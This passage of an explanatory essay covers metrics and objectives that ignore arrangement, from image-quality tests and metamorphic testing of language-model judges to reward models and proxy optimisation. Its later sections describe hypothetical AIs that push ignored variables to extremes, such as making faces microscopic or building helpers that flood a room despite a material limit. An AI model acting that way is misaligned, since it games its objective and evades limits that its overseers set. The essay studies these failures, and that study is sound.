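This produces two images with the same MSE and very different SSIM. Swapping the scores gives two images with the same SSIM and very different MSE. People then see each pair beside the original and choose the image that looks better. If they choose easily and consistently, the score that was equal for that pair doesn't measure a difference they can see.

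In their 2008 experiment, Wang and Simoncelli showed five people, one of whom was an author, 200 pairs of images made from ten photographs at ten noise levels. At low noise levels, nobody could tell the images in a pair apart. At medium and high levels, the images were much easier to tell apart in pairs with equal MSE than in pairs with equal SSIM. The participants agreed about which image was better when MSE was equal, but had quite different opinions when SSIM was equal.

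The 2004 experiments showed that severe damage to a small area still had little effect on SSIM, because SSIM averages over patches. Giving high-variance patches more weight largely fixed this in those tests. But a weighted average still doesn't depend on where the patches are, so damage to a face counts no more than damage to a similar patch of wallpaper.

A pair that people can easily tell apart is enough to show that a score is inadequate. Failing to find one proves little, because the search can stop at a local peak and miss a more revealing pair. The search can also produce images so unnatural that users may not care how a score treats them. Ma et al., in *Group MAD Competition*, avoid such images by choosing pairs from a collection of 94,880 distorted images, which they used to compare 16 quality scores. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) does the same for image classifiers, choosing the photographs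 on which they disagree most. However, neither method can find a failure that the collection doesn't contain.

### Images with equal responses in a neural network

Jacobsen and colleagues found images with equal scores without using a second score. They built a classifier that can also run backwards. It converts an image into a long list of numbers, of which 1,000 determine the probabilities of 1,000 classes and the rest don't affect the decision. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the classifier in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. An image that looks different to people but leaves the classifier's output unchanged is called an invariance-based adversarial example.

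*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* examines a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, it would still give the right answer after any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this limit to make them look like other digits. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes this small never turn one digit into another.

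Model metamers test a network's internal responses instead of its final answer. In colour vision research, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, recorded a network's responses to a photograph at one stage of processing. They then adjusted random noise until the network responded to it in nearly the same way. People chose which of 16 categories the result belonged to. For metamers from the last stages of all ten standard vision models, people's accuracy was close to chance, although the models still recognised the images. Training the networks to withstand small adversarial changes made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still did much worse than the models.

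Much of this invariance seems specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that people were better at recognising metamers that other networks also recognised. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched to several networks at once can look natural and recognisable.

The reverse test starts with changes that people don't notice. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) searches for such changes. A computer alters an image in a direction defined by a neural network, and a person sees the original, the altered version and a copy of one of them, for a fifth of a second each. The person says which one the copy matches, and the computer uses the answers to adjust the next image. People were less sensitive to changes in features from the network's early layers than in those from its later layers. This suggests that the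 network's early processing is less human-like than its later processing, at least for the textures tested.

### Tests for software and language-model judges

Programmers often don't know what a program should output, but they may know how changing the input should affect the output. Metamorphic testing uses this knowledge. For example, a program that squares numbers should give the same result for 3 and −3. Meta, NASA and Google have used the method, which *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces to a 1998 report.

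*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 such rules for language tasks. Some concern rearrangements that shouldn't matter, such as reversing the order of the sentences in a passage before asking a question about it, and others concern rearrangements that should, such as changing the order of actions. In about 561,000 tests using 36 of the rules, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 broke them 18% of the time on average. These models are now old, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current ones.

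The tests also produced many false alarms. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports false-alarm rates from 0 to 70%, depending on the rule and the task. For example, reversing the sentences in "Ana gave Bea the key. She then left" makes the text hard to interpret, so a model that changes its answer may be right to do so.

Researchers now apply similar tests to language models that grade other models' work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) pairs edits that should reverse a verdict with edits that shouldn't, such as paraphrases and layout changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models judge whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict, and the researchers set cutoffs so that the judges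 ignored at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones.

Chen and colleagues also prove that neither figure limits the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 100% on irrelevant edits and 0% on relevant ones, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit scores 0% on irrelevant edits and 100% on relevant ones. Both judges average 50% despite failing in opposite ways, so researchers should report the two figures separately.

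One can also keep the answer fixed and change the objective. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criterion in an experiment on medical conversations. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so for 16.8% of pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from LLaMA. Some of the failures may come from badly reversed criteria, which another language model wrote, although the researchers checked their quality by hand.

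### Choosing which changes to try

The number of possible rearrangements grows factorially with the number of items. The pixels in an 8 by 8 patch can be put in 64! orders, or about 10⁸⁹, which is too many to check. Random sampling doesn't solve this problem, because nearly all random orders of a photograph's pixels look like noise. The reshuffling test for Moran's I has a similar limit. It compares a real map with random ones, but doesn't show which rearrangements people care about.

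Checking swaps of neighbouring items can prove that a formula ignores order, but it can't show whether people care about order. Swapping two neighbouring pixels rarely makes a visible difference, so someone might judge every swap in a long series harmless even though together they turn a portrait into noise. Larger changes with a clear meaning, such as moving a whole group to another district or exchanging the subject and object of a sentence, are more useful for testing whether people care.

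Somebody has to choose these changes, and the test can't reveal a problem with a kind of change that nobody included. To replace hand-picked changes, a general measure of distance would always have to put two images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* proves that building such a measure is as hard as classifying the digits perfectly, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

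People's judgements also depend on the task. Two images may be equivalent to someone naming the object in them but not to someone looking for any difference between them. Feather and colleagues note that having 16 categories to choose from raises people's scores, because even a severely distorted image may contain enough clues to rule out some of them. An objective for medical scans may therefore need different tests from one for holiday photographs, even if both measure image quality.

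The order of presentation can also matter. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) gave a small language model pairs of answers in both orders. The model reached the same verdict both times in 63% of the English cases and 48% of the Swahili ones. The test covered only one model and ten reference answers per language, so the exact figures mean little, but showing every pair in both orders is an easy precaution with human judges too.

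### What preference data can't reveal

Instead of writing a formula, developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of outcomes. The usual approach, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each outcome a reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The data therefore depend only on the difference in reward between the options in each pair. Suppose people compare vaccination plan A with plan B, and plan C with plan D, but never a scattered plan with a clustered one.

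| Plan | Coverage | Unvaccinated people | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Scattered | 95 | 95 |
| B | 90% | Scattered | 90 | 90 |
| C | 95% | Clustered | 95 | 75 |
| D | 90% | Clustered | 90 | 70 |

Reward 1 ignores clustering, while reward 2 subtracts 20 points for it. In both comparisons, the plans' scores differ by 5 points under either reward, so both rewards predict that people will choose the plan with higher coverage 99.3% of the time. A million more comparisons of the same two kinds wouldn't help to choose between the rewards. But if a city has to choose between B and C, it would choose C under reward 1 and B under reward 2.

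The same is true of any function h that depends only on the arrangement. If the two options in every pair have the same arrangement, adding h to the reward adds the same amount to both, so it cancels out of the difference. The data may show how much people value coverage within each arrangement, but not how they rank one arrangement against another. A similar problem arises if the arrangement varies within pairs but the clustered plan always has lower coverage, because people who choose the other plan could be responding to either difference.

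Collecting more data from the same source may not supply the missing comparisons. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* observes that the standard dataset of handwritten digits contains only centred, straightened images, so even an infinite version of it might not include the edited digits that revealed the classifier's excessive invariance.

A reward model trained without these comparisons may still respond to arrangement, but this comes from the model or its training method, not from people's choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found something similar with length. When researchers swapped half of the preference labels at random, removing all information about what people preferred, the rewards still had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length.

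To learn whether people care about clustering, a developer needs comparisons such as A with C, where coverage is the same and only the arrangement differs. If people consistently choose A, reward 1 is wrong. To learn how much they care, the developer also needs comparisons such as B with C, where people have to give up some coverage to avoid clustering.

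## What optimisation does with an arrangement the objective ignores

A reward that ignores clustering may do little harm when people use it only to describe vaccination plans. It can do more harm when a computer searches for the plan with the highest reward, because the search may change things the reward leaves out.

### Russell's claim

The computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimising it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result very bad.

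In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky describes an AI that tries to produce as many smiling faces as possible. The objective doesn't depend on the size of the faces, but smaller faces use less material, so the highest-scoring plan makes them microscopic. Picking at random from everything that counts as a smile might also produce something odd, but it would not favour the smallest size.

Russell's "often" is important because the claim holds when an extreme value of the ignored variable helps to raise the score. Size and number compete for material, so the search drives size down. If all paints cost the same, the search would not push the faces towards any particular colour.

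Asking for an ordinary amount instead of a maximum doesn't always remove the pressure to keep optimising. Suppose a water company tries to keep a reservoir at 15 metres by minimising the average of (v − 15)², where v is the level. This average equals the variance of v plus the squared gap between the average level and 15. If normal operation gives an average of 15 with a standard deviation of 2, the penalty is 4. Extra pumps that cut the standard deviation to 0.5 reduce the penalty to 0.25, and more pumps would reduce it further. If the objective doesn't count the cost of pumps, the company can keep improving its score by building them. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an agent that only has to put four buckets of water in a cauldron. The agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that fill the cauldron again and again.

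### A shared limit on resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and people's utility U(s) rises with every one of them. The agent instead optimises a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those. Two limits apply:

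C(s) ≤ 0 and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i

C represents the shared resources. It is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses more of those resources. Each bᵢ is the lowest value attribute i can take.

Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest value there. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed capacity to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so the state would not have been optimal.

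They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, no attribute can fall below zero, and the agent raises the first two equally while lowering the last two equally.

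| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy helps at first but later does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this with an attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of capacity used on it. They prove that a proxy made up of the most sensitive attributes guarantees an improvement near the current state, provided the agent wastes no resources. At the start, revenue and engagement are seven times as sensitive as the other two attributes. Midway, all four are equally sensitive and the guarantee ends. People would then have to change the proxy or stop the agent.

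Another theorem shows that the damage can be unlimited if and only if, for every level u, the states that C allows and that have utility of at least u form a compact set. This roughly means that nobody can go far in any direction without running out of resources or falling below u. Unlimited damage here means that, for any incomplete proxy and any level u, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or lower, as long as an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

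In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that a missing attribute may not be able to fall that far. In one of his examples, happiness x and beauty y must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither can be negative, utility is x + y and the proxy is x alone. Optimisation always ends with a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss if the world starts at (3, 3) but a gain if it starts at (2, 2). Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible level, although proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a simpler condition, that some missing attribute starts above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

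### Objectives that are nearly right

These results concern proxies that leave something out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a proxy can be if it passes a strict test of similarity to people's values. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it brings true value down to its lowest possible level as the optimiser becomes more powerful, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

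In the simplest setting there are finitely many states, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the test limits the share of states on which the proxy may be wrong. If people rate no state as perfect (1), a proxy can be catastrophic with a single error. For example, two trains approaching a junction can both go straight (0.9), just one can turn (0.7 or 0.4, depending on which), or both can turn and crash (0). A proxy that gets the first three values right but gives the crash a 1 is wrong about one state in four, and a powerful optimiser will choose the crash. If people rate m states as perfect and use at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must have at least m + 1 errors.

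They also consider a continuous world, where the proxy may differ from true value by more than a set tolerance only in a small part of the space. However strict these limits are, a catastrophic proxy still exists, because a very narrow spike can give the worst state the highest proxy score. In a third setting, the proxy depends on all the attributes people care about and rises with each, but may trade them off at different rates. Optimisation then leads to a state where no attribute can rise without another falling, but this can be any such state, including the one people like least.

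All three results concern what can exist. Cross and colleagues don't estimate how likely training is to produce such a proxy, and they describe the narrow spike as unnatural.

### Why an arrangement is different

The theorem about missing attributes doesn't apply directly to arrangements, because an arrangement need not use up any resources. If a city moves a social home to another district where land costs the same, the homes may be more evenly spread, but the city has the same amount of money left for further homes. One could list evenness as an attribute, but C would not be strictly increasing in it. The proof works only if giving up evenness frees something the agent can use, and here it frees nothing. Optimising the number of homes therefore neither pushes evenness to its minimum nor protects it.

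Cross and colleagues prove that if a proxy is catastrophic, every state tied for its top score must be bad. An objective that ignores arrangement usually has good and bad arrangements tied at the top, and the outcome depends on how the optimiser breaks the tie. An objective with such a tie isn't catastrophic by their definition, even if the optimiser always picks the worst of the tied arrangements.

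### One hundred homes in ten districts

Suppose a planner must place 100 social homes in ten districts, each with room for all of them. Land costs $10,000 per home in the cheapest district, $20,000 in the next, and so on up to $100,000. The objective is the total number of homes, so all of the about 4.3 trillion ways to divide them among the districts score 100.

| How the planner chooses | Homes in the fullest district | Land cost |
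|---|---|---|
| A random district for each home | about 15 | about $5.5 million |
| A random plan from the 4.3 trillion | about 30 | about $5.5 million |
| Lowest cost | 100 | $1 million |
| First district on a list | 100 | $1 million to $10 million |

**Chance.** Random choice gives no district an advantage, but the result depends on what the planner randomises. Choosing a district at random for each home separately nearly always gives a fairly even spread, because far more combinations of individual choices produce even plans than lopsided ones. Choosing at random among finished plans gives a lopsided plan the same chance as an even one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe conditions under which random behaviour is safe and only great competence leads to catastrophe. Random choice among the top-scoring plans can still be harmful,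 because a competent search may already have discarded every harmless plan.

If the planner chooses the cheapest plan, all 100 homes go to the district with the cheapest land. For the same reason, companies that match their electricity use by the year end up buying solar power for the cheapest hours. If the planner places 100 homes this way every year for ten years, the cheapest district will have 1,000 social homes and the others none, whereas placing each home at random would give each district about 100.

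Cost can also remove the tie. If the planner has $5.5 million and must build as many homes as possible, spreading them evenly across districts produces 100 homes, while building only in the cheapest district produces 550. An even spread now uses money that could build more homes in the cheapest district, so the reasoning of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applies, and optimisation drives evenness to its minimum.

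**Habit.** When several options tie for the highest score, many programs keep the first one they find. If the planner's software goes through the districts in alphabetical order, all 100 homes may go to the first district on the list, even if its land is the most expensive. Yudkowsky describes an agent that accepts any good enough plan, but whose way of generating plans happens to favour those that use little disk space. Marklund and colleagues need a tie-breaking rule to make their mathematics well defined, so they number the possible distributions of outcomes in advance and have the agent choose the lowest-numbered of those that tie. Habits can also help, as in the weather model FGN, where shared noise made realistic combinations of weather easier to learn.

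A few repeat runs can help to tell the three apart. If the plan changes between runs on identical data, chance is involved. If it changes when someone reorders the list of districts, the software's result depends on the order of its input. If it follows the land prices when someone alters them, the plan depends on cost.

### How much evenness is worth

The obvious repair is to add a term for the arrangement. If nᵢ is the number of homes in district i, the planner could minimise

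land cost + λ × Σ (nᵢ − 10)²

The sum measures unevenness, from 0 if every district has ten homes to 9,000 if one district has all 100. The weight λ is how many dollars the planner will pay to reduce unevenness by one point. The table shows the best plan for several weights and for a rule that caps each district at 15 homes.

| Rule | Homes per district, cheapest land first | Land cost | Unevenness |
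|---|---|---|---|
| λ = $0 | 100, then none | $1.00 million | 9,000 |
| λ = $500 | 40, 30, 20, 10, then none | $2.00 million | 2,000 |
| λ = $2,500 | 19, 17, 15, 13, 11, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | $3.85 million | 330 |
| λ = $50,000 | 10 in each | $5.50 million | 0 |
| At most 15 homes per district | 15 in each of six, 10 in the seventh, then none | $3.85 million | 450 |

Including the term is not enough, because with any weight below about $50, all 100 homes still go to the cheapest district. This is a small case of what Cross and colleagues prove about proxies that depend on everything people care about but trade it off at the wrong rates. The right weight is also hard to guess from the formula. Moving from the plan chosen at a weight of $500 to the one chosen at $2,500 costs about $1,100 per point of unevenness removed, but moving from there to a perfectly even spread costs $5,000 per point. Somebody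 has to decide whether that last step is worth $1.65 million.

The cap also puts a price on evenness, although nobody has to set it, because raising the cap from 15 to 16 would save $210,000. The capped plan costs exactly as much as the plan with a weight of $2,500, but it leaves three districts with no social homes and six others at the limit, because the optimiser uses all the freedom a constraint leaves. The advantage of a cap is that it holds whatever happens to prices. If all land prices doubled, the planner with a weight of $2,500 would concentrate the homes more, while the capped planner would still put at most 15 in any district.

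A third option is to use evenness only to break ties. If the objective counts only the number of homes, all the plans are tied, so the tie-breaker selects the even spread and the city pays $5.5 million for it. If the planner compares costs first, no other plan ties with the cheapest, so evenness has no effect. A tie-breaker therefore works well where land prices are equal, because it secures an even spread at no extra cost, but a difference of one dollar between two districts is enough to override it.

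Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest another kind of constraint, which keeps everything the proxy leaves out unchanged. A city replacing old social homes would have to keep the current number in each district. This would preserve the existing arrangement, whether it is good or bad.

### Over-optimising the repair

An added term can also go wrong under optimisation. Suppose a planner wants to reduce segregation on the 4×4 grid of eight all-A and eight all-B tracts by moving whole tracts to minimise Moran's I, which measures whether neighbours are alike. The best possible result is the checkerboard, which lowers I from 2/3, its value when the city is split into halves, to −1. But every tract still contains only one group, and so does every school that takes only its own tract's children. The dissimilarity index D remains at its maximum of 1.

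Letting the planner move individual people wouldn't necessarily help. The city whose halves are 51% and 49% group A is almost perfectly mixed, with a D of 0.02, but its I is still 2/3, so the planner would prefer the checkerboard.

Adding D to the objective solves this only if the weight on I is small enough. If the planner minimises D + λI with λ = 1, the checkerboard scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the mixed city scores 0.02 + 0.67 = 0.69, so the planner still chooses the checkerboard. The planner chooses the mixed city only if λ is below about 0.59.

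Another remedy is to stop rewarding the planner once neighbours are no more alike than chance would make them. On this grid, the average of I over random layouts is −1/15, so the penalty could be the amount by which I exceeds −1/15, or zero if it doesn't. With a weight of 1, the mixed city then scores 0.02 + 0.73 = 0.75 and the checkerboard scores 1. But layouts with an I below −1/15 all get no penalty, so the choice among those with the same D again depends on chance, cost or habit.

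Yudkowsky expects most simple patches to move the problem in this way. In his example, someone forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, to stop it from flooding the room. The agent builds small helpers that are not subject to the limit, and they flood the room.

### Spatial autocorrelation in training losses

Some researchers have added Moran's I to the loss that a neural network minimises. *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a case study of Chicago, applies it to the model's errors to keep large errors from clustering in one part of the city. The added term is I + 1, which keeps falling until I reaches −1. The loss is therefore lower when overestimates and underestimates alternate across the city than when the errors are arranged at random.

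The term also ignores the size of the errors, as *GeOT* (2024) notes about Moran's I in general. Suppose four places form a ring. One forecast has errors of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so its mean squared error is 1 and I + 1 is 1. Another has errors of 3, −3, 3 and −3, so its mean squared error is 9 and I + 1 is 0. If the weight on the added term is above 8, the second forecast has the lower loss, although its errors are all three times as large. *GeOT* proposes a different measure, based on how much surplus would have to be moved, and how far, from places where the forecast was too high to places where it was too low.

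Klemmer and Neill (2020), in *Auxiliary-task learning for geographic data with autoregressive embeddings*, use Moran's I without pushing clustering to an extreme. They train a network on its main task and on the local version of Moran's I, which measures how much each point resembles its neighbours. The network does best when its output has the same local pattern as the real data, so too little clustering counts against it as much as too much.

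They first tested this on networks that generate maps of the seabed, land elevation and tree cover, as well as simple synthetic images. The added task usually brought the generated maps 3–10% closer to real ones, but the results varied with the weight and the version of the measure. For one type of network on the synthetic images, the distance from the real data was 0.153 without the added task and from 0.094 to 0.236 with it. Klemmer and Neill explain that the added task can "overpower" the main one, so that the network starts to generate maps of Moran's I instead of the landscape. In a second experiment, networks filled in missing detail in elevation images. The added task reduced the average error by about 5%, or by about 1.5% when they used a validation set to pick the best version from each training run.

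Klemmer, Safir and Neill (2021), in *Positional Encoder Graph Neural Networks for Geographic Data*, extended the method to irregularly spaced points. Their loss is

MSE(prediction, truth) + λ × MSE(I of prediction, I of truth)

where I is the local Moran's I. They also gave the networks a positional encoder, which turns a point's coordinates into a richer description of its location. The table shows the mean squared error on test data for three types of network that had to predict values from location alone.

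| Network and data | Original | With encoder, λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Californian house prices | 0.0558 | 0.0161 | 0.0155 | 0.0156 | 0.0160 |
| GraphSAGE, Californian house prices | 0.0558 | 0.0157 | 0.0097 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| KCN, US election results | 0.0367 | 0.0598 | 0.0172 | 0.0072 | 0.0063 |
| KCN, altitudes of Danish roads | 0.0081 | 0.0025 | 0.0037 | 0.0077 | 0.0110 |

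Nearly all of GCN's improvement came from the encoder. For GraphSAGE, the Moran's I term cut the remaining error by more than a third. For KCN, which tends to overfit, the term greatly improved the poor election predictions, but on the road data, at the highest weight, it made the error more than four times as large. Klemmer and colleagues conclude that the best weight depends heavily on the data.

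These are gains in accuracy at individual points. They show that learning about spatial patterns can help a network predict, but mean squared error can't show whether the predictions became more realistically arranged. Someone who adds such a term to improve the arrangement would need to test it separately, for example with the variogram score that weather forecasters use.

Both studies also tested a network that learned the weights during training, based on how noisy each task is. In the second study, this worked as well as a well-chosen fixed weight. This method is reasonable when both terms serve the same goal, such as accuracy on new data. But the housing planner could not learn from any data on land prices how much a more even spread is worth.
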